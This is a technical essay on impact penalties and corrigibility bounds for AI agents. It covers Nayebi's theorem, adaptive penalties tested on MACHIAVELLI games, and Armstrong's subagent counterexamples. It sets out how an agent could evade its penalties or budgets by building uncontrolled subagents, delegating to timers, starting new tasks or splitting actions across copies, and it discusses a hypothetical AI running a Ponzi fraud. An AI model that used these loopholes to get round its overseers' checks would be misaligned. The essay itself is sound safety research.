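If each step independently has a one in 10,000 chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation over 1,000 steps is about 10%. To keep that chance at 1% over 10,000 steps, designers would need a per-step chance of about one in a million. An operator would have to observe about three million steps without a violation to be 95% confident of a rate that low, which is one reason to want a proof instead.

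The 63% figure assumes that violations at different steps are independent. Suppose a fault appears in one run in 10,000 and makes the agent break the rule at every step of that run. The chance per step is still 1 in 10,000, and the average number of violations per run is still one, but nearly every run has none. If instead every run contains exactly one violation, at a random step, both numbers stay the same, but the chance of at least one violation is 100%. Designers who don't know how the failures are related can only add up the per-step chances, which gives an upper limit called the *union bound*. Here the limit is 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, so it doesn't rule out a violation in every run.

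### An impact penalty among five ranked goals

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by the computer scientist Aran Nayebi, contains a proof that covers an AUP-style penalty over many steps. A *corrigible* agent is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. In each round of Nayebi's game, the agent can ask a person to approve an action, act without asking, or switch itself off. Its reward is a weighted sum of five scores, in this order of priority:

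1. waiting for approval
2. keeping the off-switch working
3. telling the truth
4. having a low impact
5. doing the task

The weights fall from w₁ to w₅, with gaps large enough that success at the task can't make up for failure on a goal with a larger weight. The impact penalty, which lies between 0 and 1, is the average change in a set of auxiliary scores compared with doing nothing for one round. The agent can't see the whole state, so it uses its beliefs about the state to calculate the change.

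A round counts as a failure if the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies, or incurs any impact penalty above zero. Nayebi's Theorem 3 gives a limit on the chance of any failure in T rounds:

$$\Pr(\text{any failure})\;\le\;\varepsilon\, C\;\frac{1-\gamma^{-T}}{1-\gamma^{-1}}$$

Here ε combines two errors: how far the agent's plan falls short of the best possible discounted reward, and how far its learned reward differs from the intended one. The fraction is the sum 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + ..., with one term per round. C depends on three margins, for unapproved moves, lies and impact. Each margin is the least reward that the agent loses in a round through that kind of failure. If Δⱼ is a margin, then

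$$C=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\frac{1}{\Delta_j-\varepsilon_0},\qquad \varepsilon_0=\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(w_1+w_2+w_3+w_4+Bw_5)$$

where B is the largest possible task reward and ε₀ is the most that a failure could gain the agent in later rounds. Every margin has to be larger than ε₀. If there are no errors at all, ε is zero and the agent never fails, however long the run. The theorem also covers agents that start other agents, provided that each new agent inherits the same five goals.

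The proof compares the agent with a corrected copy of itself. Suppose the agent fails in round t with probability P. Replacing the failure with the right move gains at least PΔ in that round and loses at most Pε₀ later, and discounting multiplies both by γᵗ. The agent is within ε of the best possible total, so the net gain can't exceed ε. P is therefore at most ε/(γᵗ(Δ − ε₀)). Summing this bound over the three kinds of failure and all T rounds gives the theorem.

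### Testing the bound

The condition on the margins is very strict, because it can hold only if the discount factor γ is below 1/11. The impact margin is at most w₄ and has to exceed ε₀. The first three weights are all larger than w₄, so ε₀ is more than 8w₄γ/(1 − γ), and γ has to be below 1/9. The margin for unapproved moves has to exceed ε₀ too, which forces w₁ further above w₃ and lowers the limit to 1/11. With a discount factor that low, a reward three rounds away has less than a thousandth of its full weight. Turner and colleagues' default discount factor was 0.996. The version of the theorem published in February 2026 has the same condition as the 2025 preprint.

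In an early version of the proof, the limit is 1/3, and the suggestion for higher values of γ is to cap the size of rewards. The 1/3 figure doesn't account for the fact that w₁, w₂ and w₃ must rise along with w₄. Capping rewards doesn't help once γ reaches 1/2, because if no reward is larger than M in size, a failure can lower the reward in its own round by at most 2M, while later rewards can make up for as much as 2Mγ/(1 − γ), which is then at least 2M.

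For values of γ that meet the condition, the last factor in the bound grows extremely fast with the number of rounds. At γ = 1/11 it is about 2.6 billion for ten rounds, and for 1,000 rounds it has 1,041 digits. Lower values of γ make it larger. If γ is 0.05, the first four weights are 2, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, and the task's weight is negligible, then C is about 8. To bring the bound for ten rounds down to 1%, the designers would need an ε of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, roughly ten times the rounding error of ordinary 64-bit arithmetic.

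Discounting causes this growth. At γ = 1/11, a failure in the tenth round has less than a two-billionth of the weight of a failure in the first. An agent that behaves well for nine rounds and then fails can therefore still have a nearly optimal total, so a proof that assumes only such a total can't rule it out. A stronger assumption would remove the growth. If the agent comes within ε of the best possible result from every situation it reaches, with the current round at full weight, the same argument limits the chance of failure to εC in each round and TεC over T rounds. To limit the chance of failure to 1% over 10,000 rounds, εC would have to be one in a million, as in the opening example, and γ would still have to be below 1/11.

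Small side effects make the condition even stricter, because the impact margin shrinks with the smallest penalty above zero. If that penalty is 0.001, γ has to be below about 1/9,000. Nayebi suggests either rounding every penalty up to a multiple of some fixed amount or ignoring penalties below a threshold. With a threshold, an agent could take any number of actions whose penalties fall below it without a single failure, however large the total penalty.

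### A meter for lost control

Another part of the theorem concerns people gradually losing control of the agent. Nayebi represents this with a meter that starts at 0 and means complete loss of control at 1. Each action adds an amount that the designers set, plus random noise that averages zero. As long as the agent doesn't fail, the chance that the meter ever passes a level m within T rounds is at most

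$$e^{-m^2/(2T)}$$

The meter can't go above 1, so this bound is at least 0.61 for one round, 0.95 for ten and 0.9995 for 1,000. Nayebi correctly describes the probability as "strictly bounded away from 1", but that gives an operator almost no information.

The bound is so weak partly because the proof allows the meter to move across its whole range in one round. If the noise never exceeds 0.01, a sharper version of the same inequality limits the risk to 0.7% over 1,000 rounds. Over 10,000 rounds the limit rises to 61%, and the actual risk can also be high. A meter that moves up or down by 0.01 at random each round reaches 1 within 10,000 rounds in about a third of runs, even if no action raises its expected value.

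The theorem's last part is about whether people end up better off than if they had shut the agent down immediately. The condition for this holds only if the expected task reward is at its maximum in every round and ε is exactly zero.

Nayebi says the results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs". In the early version, Nayebi adds that existing ways of measuring honesty and impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, but that agents working for hours with tools will need richer data. Nayebi also proposes there that the gaps between the weights widen automatically as γ approaches 1. Wider gaps can't get past the limit of 1/11, because larger weights raise ε₀ as well as the margins.

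Nayebi proves that no program can always decide whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever fail. Checking a finite number of steps by simulation is easier. But the checking program in the early version classifies an agent as safe if its estimated chance of failure is below 1/4, so an agent that fails in one run out of ten would probably pass.

### Adjusting the penalty after each loss

Overman and Bayati guarantee less, but their guarantee remains useful over long runs. They don't need an optimal agent or a correct model of the world. After each action, someone records a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and the penalty's coefficient λ changes according to

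$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

where α is the target for the average loss and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.01 and η = 0.1, an action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.099, and a harmless action lowers it by 0.001. It therefore takes 99 harmless actions to cancel one harmful one.

Adding up the adjustments over T steps shows that the total loss equals αT plus the overall change in λ divided by η. λ can't keep rising, because above some level λ̄ the agent always chooses the cautious alternative, which Overman and Bayati assume has no loss. λ can therefore never be more than η above λ̄, provided it starts no higher than that. If it starts at λ₀, then

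$$\text{average loss}\;\le\;\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{T}$$

This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets. With λ₀ = 0, λ̄ = 1 and the same α and η, the agent can cause at most 111 losses of size 1 in 10,000 steps. Of these, 100 come from the target and 11 from the time λ takes to adjust.

These losses can come in a row. Suppose λ starts at 1 and the agent has no opportunity to do harm for 9,900 steps, so λ falls to −8.9. If a tempting harmful action then becomes available at every step, the agent can take it on 100 consecutive steps before λ is back at 1, and the average is still exactly 1%. While λ is negative, the agent also gets a bonus for actions that the overseers score differently from the cautious one. Designers can prevent both problems by never letting λ fall below zero. The guarantee still holds, and a burst can then contain at most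 11 losses.

The guarantee is weakest for actions with small penalties. λ̄ is the largest advantage that any action has over the cautious alternative, divided by that action's penalty. If a harmful action has an advantage of 1 and a penalty of 0.001, λ̄ is at least 1,000. With η = 0.1, the adjustment period alone allows at least 10,000 losses, so the bound permits a loss at every step of a 10,000-step run. A larger η shortens this period but makes λ change more after each loss. If the overseers give a harmful action the same scores as the cautious one, its penalty is zero and no value of λ will deter the agent.

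Delays in discovering losses also weaken the guarantee. If people take up to D steps after an action to discover the loss it caused, the limit on the total loss rises by D. In the example, a delay of up to 1,000 steps raises the limit from 111 losses to 1,111. A judge who consistently underestimates losses by 0.01 per step raises it by another 100 over 10,000 steps.

### Tests in text games and a gridworld

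Overman and Bayati tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures labeled for 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as stealing and deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, choosing from about five actions at each step. Five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the actions, each for one concern, such as honesty or physical and emotional harm. The cautious alternative was the action with the fewest violations, and the loss was the number of violations above that minimum. Each result is an average over ten runs of 100 steps.

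| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The rates came fairly close to their targets. Overman and Bayati attribute the 6.2% to the short runs, in which the adjustment period still matters. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the agent with a 15% target earned as much as the one with no penalty, but in *Pendragon Rising* every target reduced the reward substantially. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the violations, so any it overlooked are missing from both the adjustments and the results.

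A separate gridworld test compared the method with AUP at a fixed λ over runs of 1,000 steps. The agent had to cross a grid where animals were common in summer and rare in winter, and any step that harmed an animal counted as a loss of 1. At nearly the same loss rate, about 23%, the adjusted agent earned a reward of 70 and the fixed-λ agent earned 62. The adjusted agent's loss rate also varied much less between runs.

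The same test shows how a loss rate can differ from total harm. Over 70 steps in each season, the adjusted agent's harm, counted in animals, was 61 in summer and 55 in winter, compared with 88 and 19 for the fixed agent. The adjusted agent did slightly more harm in total, 116 against 107. These are single runs, but the method controls only the share of steps that do harm.

### Any failure, an average or a total

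Nayebi's theorem limits the probability of any failure. If the bound were 1%, at least 99% of runs would have no impact penalties. In the remaining runs, the theorem would not limit the number or size of the failures. Overman and Bayati's guarantee limits an average rate, so the number of losses it allows grows with the length of the run. A target of 1% permits about 100 losses in 10,000 steps and about 1,000 in 100,000. The triangle inequality limits the total impact, but only if the agent's model is correct.

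Designers can turn Overman and Bayati's limit on average loss into a limit on total loss by setting α to zero. λ then rises after every loss and never falls, so the total loss can't exceed (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1, however long the run. In the example with λ̄ = 1, this limit is 11. The drawback is that the agent never becomes less cautious. In the same example, λ reaches λ̄ after ten losses of size 1, and the agent takes the cautious alternative at every later step.

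## When the agent builds or starts other agents

The limits described so far all add up the penalties for one agent's own actions. An agent that can start another agent, called a *subagent*, can get a task done without doing the work itself. Language-model agents routinely start subagents, often with a single command. A penalty based on what the first agent could achieve can miss much of what the subagent does.

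### The corridor past the red button

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) gives a counterexample in a gridworld. A robot earns a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button. The penalty uses one auxiliary reward, which is 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button. In this version, the penalty counts only gains in the robot's ability to earn the auxiliary reward. The robot starts 8 moves from the red button, so it gets a penalty whenever it could reach that button in fewer than 8 moves.

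A short corridor leads to the blue button but passes close to the red one. If the penalty is large, the robot takes a detour of 28 moves instead. With γ = 0.9, the reward at the end of the detour is worth 0.9²⁸, or about 0.05.

The robot can also assemble a second robot, which reaches the blue button through the short corridor in 9 moves. If the assembly takes 5 moves, the reward is worth 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23. The first robot stays 8 moves from the red button, so its ability to press that button remains 0.9⁸ = 0.43 and the penalty is zero. But the second robot comes within one move of the red button as it walks past. A penalty based on the second robot's ability would be 0.9 − 0.43 = 0.47 at that moment.

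This works only if the first robot gives up control. If it could order the second robot onto the red button, its own ability would rise to 0.9 and the penalty would rise too. The penalty therefore favors subagents that nobody controls, not even the agent that built them.

### Whose abilities count

The formal reason is that the value function belongs to the first agent. Let v(s; π, ρ) be the auxiliary reward that accumulates from state s if the agent follows policy π and the subagent follows policy ρ. The subagent may respond to what the agent does, so its policy is some function σ(π). The penalty uses

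$$V_{\text{agent}}(s)=\max_{\pi} v\big(s;\pi,\sigma(\pi)\big)$$

but what the two could do together is

$$V_{\text{pair}}(s)=\max_{\pi,\rho} v(s;\pi,\rho)$$

The second value is always at least as large as the first, because the maximum covers every policy the subagent could have, including its actual one. Armstrong calls a measure *indexical* if it depends on what one particular agent could do.

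The difference is harmless for a measure that counts only losses of ability, such as relative reachability. The pair can do at least as much as the agent alone, so it can't have lost more ability than the agent has. With the inaction baseline, limiting the agent's losses also limits the pair's.

The inequality doesn't limit gains, since the pair may have gained far more than the agent. There is still a weaker limit, because the agent's value is a maximum and the auxiliary reward that the two actually collect can't exceed it. In the gridworld, the second robot is allowed to walk past the red button but not to press it, so the rule now forbids only pressing the button, not being able to press it.

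AUP penalizes both gains and losses, but it only prevents the pair from becoming too weak, not from becoming very powerful. Armstrong considers this more damaging to AUP than to relative reachability, because AUP was meant to limit power. Naiff and Goel point out that extra power weakens relative reachability as well, because a powerful agent can make large changes and still be able to reverse them. An agent whose subagent will rebuild any house on command can demolish a street of houses with almost no loss of reachability.

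A measure that lists facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka (Armstrong and Levinstein's example), doesn't have this problem, because a broken vase counts the same whichever robot broke it.

Designers might try to repair an indexical measure by adding the subagent's abilities to the agent's, but they would first need to define a subagent. Armstrong compares a robot with a fixed program to a boulder rolling past the red button. Neither will turn aside, and it makes little sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it pursued another goal.

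A commenter on the essay says the loophole exists because the penalty doesn't distinguish subagents from people. Removing the comparison with the no-op might close it, but the agent would then have a reason to stop people from getting better at the auxiliary goals. The commenter expects robust measures to need details of the particular environment, much as people consider a child's age before blaming the parents for a broken vase. Turner disagrees and considers responsibility a misleading distraction in measuring impact.

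### The baseline and the measure

Replying to Armstrong, Krakovna asked whether the problem came entirely from the stepwise baseline or partly from measures of ability. It comes from both, and they cause different failures.

With the stepwise inaction baseline and no rollouts, every measure fails, even a list of facts. Once the subagent is running, the first agent can choose the no-op at every remaining step. The actual state then equals the baseline, so the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does.

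Inaction rollouts correct this by including the subagent's later work in the penalty for starting it. From then on, the results are the same as with the inaction baseline. A list of facts misses nothing within the rollout, and relative reachability still registers losses, but AUP mostly misses gains in the two agents' combined power. Armstrong adds that the first agent has to behave the same way in the rollout and the baseline. Otherwise the subagent can behave differently in the simulated future than in the real one, and the penalty may again restrict nothing.

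The table shows which of a subagent's later effects the penalties include, assuming that rollouts are long enough.

| Measure | Stepwise inaction, no rollouts | Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the world | none | all listed facts | all listed facts |
| Relative reachability | none | losses | losses |
| AUP | none | losses, but few gains in power | losses, but few gains in power |

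Turner claimed in *Towards a New Impact Measure* that creating a high-impact successor is "basically just as impactful as being that successor agent", because AUP doesn't depend on who is to blame. With long rollouts, this holds for abilities that the first agent loses, but Armstrong's example shows that it fails for power that the successor gains and the first agent does not.

The counterexample has only one auxiliary goal and is not backed by an experiment with a trained agent. Armstrong acknowledges that a large set of goals would constrain a subagent much more. Krakovna suggested choosing auxiliary goals that any active subagent would achieve, so that starting one would always incur a penalty. But delegation would still be attractive if that penalty were lower than the penalty for doing the work directly.

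### One step, one penalty

Delegation changes the sum even if the measure is a plain count of broken vases. Suppose a room has 100 vases, and the agent can either break them one at a time or start a subagent that does so. The penalties add up as follows:

| Who breaks the vases | Sum without rollouts | Sum with rollouts to the end of the run |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 100 | 100 |
| A subagent with no penalty of its own | 0 | 100 |
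| A subagent with the same penalty | 100 | 200 |

In the second row, with rollouts, the whole penalty of 100 falls on the step that starts the subagent. The triangle inequality still applies, because the subagent is part of the world that the rollout simulates. A rollout that stops after nine steps would include only nine of the vases.

The single large penalty matters if the operator limits each action separately. With a limit of one vase per action, the agent could break all 100 vases itself, one at a time, and pass every check. With full rollouts, the same limit would stop it from starting the subagent. Without rollouts, the operator would see one apparently harmless action followed by a long period of inactivity.

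Rollouts can make delegation more attractive when the sum of the penalties is capped or subtracted from the reward. In the earlier example, an agent that flipped a switch 1,000 times accumulated a penalty of 10, although the switch ended where it started. If the agent instead sets a timer that makes the same 1,000 flips, the rollout compares only the final states and the penalty is zero. The total impact is also zero, so the bound holds. But the agent now has a reason to delegate any task with many reversible steps, and it avoids more of the penalty when the task is longer.

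Rollouts also require the agent to predict what the subagent will do. This is easy for a timer, but if the subagent is as capable as its parent and works through thousands of steps, an accurate prediction may take as much computation as the work itself. If the prediction leaves out a side effect, that effect becomes part of the baseline and no later penalty includes it.

### Inheriting the penalty

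Designers can avoid these long predictions by giving every subagent its own penalty, as the theorem in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* assumes. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) designed a safety layer that keeps an agent from resisting changes to its goals, and found that agents with this layer have an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. An agent that protects its own safeguards won't necessarily pass them on to its subagents. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), Holtman still considered the mathematics of safe subagents largely an open problem.

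A subagent that inherits the penalty formula can still gain power without a penalty if the formula refers to the original agent's abilities, because the subagent only has to keep those abilities steady. Designers therefore have to make each copy of the formula refer to the agent that uses it.

AUP's standard scaling creates another problem because it divides the penalty by the agent's current ability. Suppose the parent's auxiliary values add up to 10 and a more capable subagent's add up to 100. An absolute change of 1 gives the parent a scaled penalty of 0.1 and the subagent a scaled penalty of 0.01. If both have the same penalty cap, the subagent is allowed ten times as much change. Using one fixed divisor for the parent and all its subagents would prevent this.

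The sum in the table is 200 because each vase is counted twice, once when the parent starts the subagent and once when the subagent breaks the vase. Designers can count each vase only once by assuming in the parent's rollouts that any subagent with its own penalty stays idle. Timers, scripts and other processes without a penalty must stay active in the rollouts, and so must people, because, as Naiff and Goel note, an agent could persuade a person to do the work.

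### Inheriting the budget

If each new agent receives a full copy of its parent's impact budget, the total allowance grows with the number of agents. Suppose an agent has a budget of 10 units and starts 10 subagents, each of which starts 10 more. Together, the 111 agents may use 1,110 units. One more generation raises the total to 11,110. An agent that has used up its own budget could continue its task by starting a subagent with a fresh budget.

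Recent work on spending limits for teams of AI agents deals with the same arithmetic for money, computation and data. The usual solution is to divide the parent's budget instead of copying it:

$$\text{parent's own use}+\sum \text{subagents' budgets}\;\le\;\text{parent's budget}$$

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that this rule keeps the first agent and all its descendants within the first agent's budget. An agent without subagents can't exceed its own budget. If each subagent and its descendants stay within the subagent's budget, the rule keeps the parent's total within the parent's budget too. The same argument then applies to each earlier generation, up to the first agent.

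Someone still has to decide how to divide the budget. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes equal shares, shares based on the estimated difficulty of each job, and negotiated shares, usually with 10–15% held in reserve. With a budget of 10 units and a 10% reserve, 10 subagents with equal shares get 0.9 units each. No subagent can then do a job with an impact of 1 unit, even though the family's budget would cover several such jobs. Returning unused shares to a common pool reduces this waste.

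*L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that can extend themselves, treats a subagent's budget as a loan from its parent. The system refuses any loan larger than the parent's remaining budget and returns the loan when the subagent retires. An impact budget would need a stricter rule that returns only the unused part, because side effects such as a broken vase remain after the subagent retires.

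Even when a parent agent divides its side-effect budget correctly, its subagents can cause more effects than the budget allows. Suppose the parent gives a subagent one unit to delete a file, gets no reply, takes the unit back and gives it to a second subagent for another deletion. If the first subagent was only slow, the subagents make two deletions with one unit. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) addresses this case by returning a unit only after a check shows that the action had no effect. If nobody can establish what happened, the agents can never use that unit again.

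*FactGate* (2026), which limits how much data agents can see, keeps one account for the first agent and all its descendants. A person must approve each new subagent, and if a parent and its subagent request the same fact, the system counts it once. But a second task for the same user opens a separate account. An agent can therefore get a fresh budget by persuading its user to start a new task, even if the agents in each task stay within that task's budget.

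## When many copies act at the same time

Even if all the agents share one account, the operator still has to decide how much to subtract for each action when several agents act at once. Comparing an action with doing nothing doesn't specify what the other agents are assumed to do, and different assumptions lead to very different totals.

### Three ways to charge a copy

Suppose n copies of an agent each choose one action at the same moment. For any group S of copies, let J(S) be the impact if the copies in S act and the others do nothing. If no copy acts, there is no impact, so J(∅) = 0. If N is the whole fleet, J(N) is the total impact. Designers could charge copy i in three ways:

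- As if alone: J({i}), the impact that copy i would have if every other copy did nothing.
- As the last to join: J(N) − J(N without i), the impact that copy i adds when all the others act.
- In a fixed order: J({1, ..., i}) − J({1, ..., i−1}), the impact that copy i adds to the copies numbered before it.

A copy receives the as-if-alone charge if its model of the world leaves out the other copies, as in the earlier example of the 1,000 backups. It receives the last-to-join charge if its model includes the other copies and treats their actions as fixed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the last-to-join formula as a way to estimate how much each agent contributed to a team's result.

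Of the three, only the ordered charges always add up to the total impact:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(J(\{1,\dots,i\})-J(\{1,\dots,i-1\})\big)=J(N)$$

The terms in between cancel, as the intermediate values did for a single agent. If designers instead penalize each copy by the distance between the two outcomes, the penalties sum to at least J(N) by the triangle inequality.

### Steps come in an order and copies do not

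With inaction rollouts, each step penalty for a single agent comes from a comparison that includes the agent's earlier actions and leaves out its later ones. The actions already have an order in time, so the designer of the penalty doesn't have to choose one. Copies that act simultaneously have no such order, so a bound that holds for one agent taking 100 actions can fail for 100 copies taking one action each.

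Suppose a fish stock recovers from up to 49 catches but collapses after the 50th, and the measure counts the collapse as an impact of 100. If one agent makes 100 catches in a row, its first 49 catches add no penalty. The 50th adds 100, because the stock would have survived if the agent had stopped at 49. The remaining catches add nothing, so the penalties sum to 100, which equals the total impact.

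Suppose 100 copies each make one catch at the same moment. If a copy ignores the others, it calculates that its own catch does no lasting harm. If it assumes the other 99 catches will happen, it calculates that the fish stock will collapse whether or not it fishes. In both cases every copy's penalty is zero, even though their combined catches make the stock collapse.

Spreading the catches over a week doesn't necessarily help. If one copy fishes on Monday and the other 99 are due to fish on Tuesday, a rollout in which only the first copy stops will still include Tuesday's catches, so the collapse is already in the baseline. To get ordered charges, designers have to stop every copy in both simulated futures, not just the one whose action they are evaluating.

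Actions chosen at the same moment have to be put in order. A server that handles requests one at a time can do this, provided that it calculates the penalties and counts each approved action before it considers the next one. Mohammadi's shared budget for purchases relied on this kind of accounting.

### One hundred copies

The fish stock is one of three cases in which 100 copies have a total impact of 100. In the second, each copy breaks a different vase, which has an impact of 1. In the third, each copy pours a chemical into a reservoir, and any one copy's share is enough to make all the water undrinkable.

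| Case | Total impact | Sum of charges as if alone | Sum of last-to-join charges | Sum of ordered charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate vases | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reservoir | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Fish stock | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The three methods agree on the vases because no copy's action changes the effect of another's. In the reservoir case, each copy would have done all the damage by itself, so charging each copy as if it acted alone counts the damage 100 times. Charging each copy as if it joined last gives zero, because the water would be undrinkable even without that copy's contribution.

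The last-to-join charges for the fish stock also change abruptly with the size of the fleet. With exactly 50 copies, each could have saved the stock by not fishing, so each is charged 100, for a total of 5,000. With 51 copies, none is charged, because no single copy could have saved the stock by not fishing.

Designers can get an upper bound on total impact from simultaneous charges if they know how the effects combine. If a copy never adds more impact to a larger group than to a smaller one, as in the reservoir, its ordered charge is at most its as-if-alone charge, so the as-if-alone charges add up to at least the total impact. If a copy never adds less impact to a larger group, the last-to-join charges give the upper bound. This is true of the deleted backups, where every copy is charged for the whole file if it takes the other 999 deletions as given. The fish stock fits neither case, because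 an extra catch adds no impact at first, then all of it, then none again.

The choice of deviation measure can create the same problem even if the copies' effects are physically independent. Under relative reachability with γᵣ = 1, breaking all 100 vases has a total impact of just under 1. If each copy is penalized as if it acted alone, each penalty is 0.5 and the sum is 50. If each is penalized as if it joined last, each penalty is about 10⁻³⁰, so copies that correctly predict one another's actions can break every vase with almost no penalty. With one auxiliary goal per vase and a fixed divisor, the two methods give equal penalties again.

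### Equal shares and Shapley shares

Designers who don't want each copy's penalty to depend on an arbitrary order could calculate J(N) and divide it equally among the copies. Every copy would then get a penalty of 1 in each of the three cases. But equal division also penalizes copies that did nothing. If 60 copies fish and 40 stay idle, each of the 100 still gets a penalty of 1.

The *Shapley value*, a standard method for dividing a joint result, avoids this by averaging a copy's ordered charge over all possible orders:

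$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(J(S\cup\{i\})-J(S)\big)$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the copies in S come before copy i. If all 100 copies fish, each is in 50th place in 1% of the orders, so each copy's share is 1. If only 60 fish, each of those has a share of about 1.67, and the idle copies have a share of 0. The shares always add up to J(N), because the charges in each order add up to J(N).

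Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, apply this method to two cars that approach a snowy junction. If car 1 brakes, it fails to stop 20% of the time, and car 2 fails 60% of the time. Neither car brakes, so they crash. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which leaves 0.88 to divide. If only car 2 had braked, the chance would have been 0.6, and if only car 1 had, it would have been 0.2. These four probabilities give the following charges:

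| Method | Car 1 | Car 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| As if alone | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Last to join | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| In order, car 1 first | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| In order, car 2 first | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Equal shares | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Shapley shares | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.88 |

Car 1 has the larger Shapley share because it was more likely to be able to stop. Mu and Najib assume that the agents outside the group S do whatever makes the crash least likely, rather than a no-op, which for a moving car would mean not braking.

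Calculating exact Shapley shares for 100 different agents means averaging over about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings of the agents. The calculation is much easier for identical copies, because only the number that act matters. Designers could also draw a single ordering at random. The penalties would then sum exactly to the total, and each agent's expected penalty would equal its Shapley share.

Charges can add up to the correct total and still fail to prevent the harm. Suppose each catch earns a copy a reward of 1.5, and the operator subtracts the charges from the rewards. With ordered charges, the 50th copy would be charged 100 for fishing, so it doesn't fish. Every later copy faces the same charge and doesn't fish either. The fleet makes 49 catches, earns 73.5 and leaves the stock intact. With Shapley shares, if all 100 copies fish, each earns 1.5 and is charged 1. A copy that stopped would lose 0.5,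 so none has a reason to stop. The fleet earns 150, which falls to 50 after the penalty of 100, and no fish are left.

Subtracting the full joint penalty from every copy's reward doesn't help either. Each copy then loses 100, but it would still lose 100 if it stopped fishing while the others continued. A copy can change the joint penalty only by its last-to-join charge, which is zero here.

### Two coordinates for one laser

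Effects that appear only in combination can also be useful. Armstrong's essay *high impact from low impact* describes an asteroid on its way to Earth and a laser that could destroy it. An AI designed to have a low impact would refuse to aim the laser, because saving the planet is a very large impact. Armstrong therefore has one AI supply the x-coordinate and another the y-coordinate, each assuming that something will scramble the other's output. Under that assumption the laser would miss, so each AI can give the correct coordinate without expecting any significant effect. The operators then combine the two coordinates and destroy the asteroid.

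Measured by J, each AI has zero impact if it acts alone, but the two together have an enormous impact. The plan works because each AI is penalized for the impact it would have alone. If either were penalized for the impact it adds when the other is already taking part, it would count the whole rescue as its own impact and refuse.

Armstrong and Levinstein give a more formal version with two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice gives no weight to outcomes in which Bob is on, so it can be almost certain that Bob is on and still choose its output entirely for the unlikely case in which Bob is off. A commenter extended the idea to yes-or-no questions. One AI solves an unrelated yes-or-no puzzle that people can't solve, and reports the solution. The other reports only whether the answer to the real question matches that solution. People learn nothing about the real question from either output alone, but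 they can work out the answer from both.

One reader of the essay pointed out that the first AI should allow for some chance that people will get the y-coordinate another way, and asked why designers would mention the second AI at all. Another argued that if designers can make an AI act on a false assumption, they don't need two coordinates, and if they can't, the AI will see through the plan. Armstrong replied that "deflect the asteroid without any other undue impact" is hard to define, whereas a false belief and a general limit on impact are both easier to specify.

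A more worrying objection is that if each AI assumes the asteroid will hit, its actions will seem to have little effect after the collision. The commenter imagines an AI that raises money for computing hardware with a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The AI recruits only people who wouldn't want to withdraw their savings before the collision. The fraud has almost no impact compared with a baseline in which the world is destroyed, but the laser then saves the world and the investors lose their money. The same flaw appears in the example of the car that crashes if the agent does nothing.

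A comment on *link paper on reduced impact ideas* suggests that people with a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid could use a system that only solves equations. If the AI has to work out the physics itself, even a "correct" coordinate might affect the world in ways nobody intended. Another commenter replied that the example was meant to illustrate how two uncoordinated AIs can limit their impact, not to propose an asteroid defense.

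Armstrong later focused on a different flaw. The first AI could build a robot that supplies the right coordinate if the second AI is off and does something else entirely if it is on. The robot's low impact is guaranteed only if the second AI is off, which it isn't. Armstrong proposed requiring that even a very intelligent observer couldn't tell from the first AI's output that the second AI's status mattered. The robot would then presumably behave the same way in both cases. Armstrong acknowledged gaps in this suggestion, and he and Levinstein found no easy way to exclude rules such as "if the AI is off, nothing happens; if it is on, a nuclear war starts".

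They also say that the plan fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other. Each would have to act as though the other were off while watching it move, and its behavior would probably become undefined. Copies that work on the same files or draw on the same fish stock would constantly be in this position.

This weakens the paper's suggestion of making each AI indifferent to the others. Indifference removes any reason to coordinate, but it also means that each AI is penalized as if it were acting alone, so if 100 indifferent copies fish, the stock collapses. The paper uses indifference both to prevent large joint effects and to produce one.

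### Comparing with a world in which no copy runs

Designers can avoid these gaps by comparing the actual world with one in which the whole fleet is off. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline for a single AI is the world in which a signal fails to turn it on. If one signal starts all 100 copies, the corresponding baseline is the world in which none of them is turned on, and the measured difference, J(N), includes the full collapse of the fish stock.

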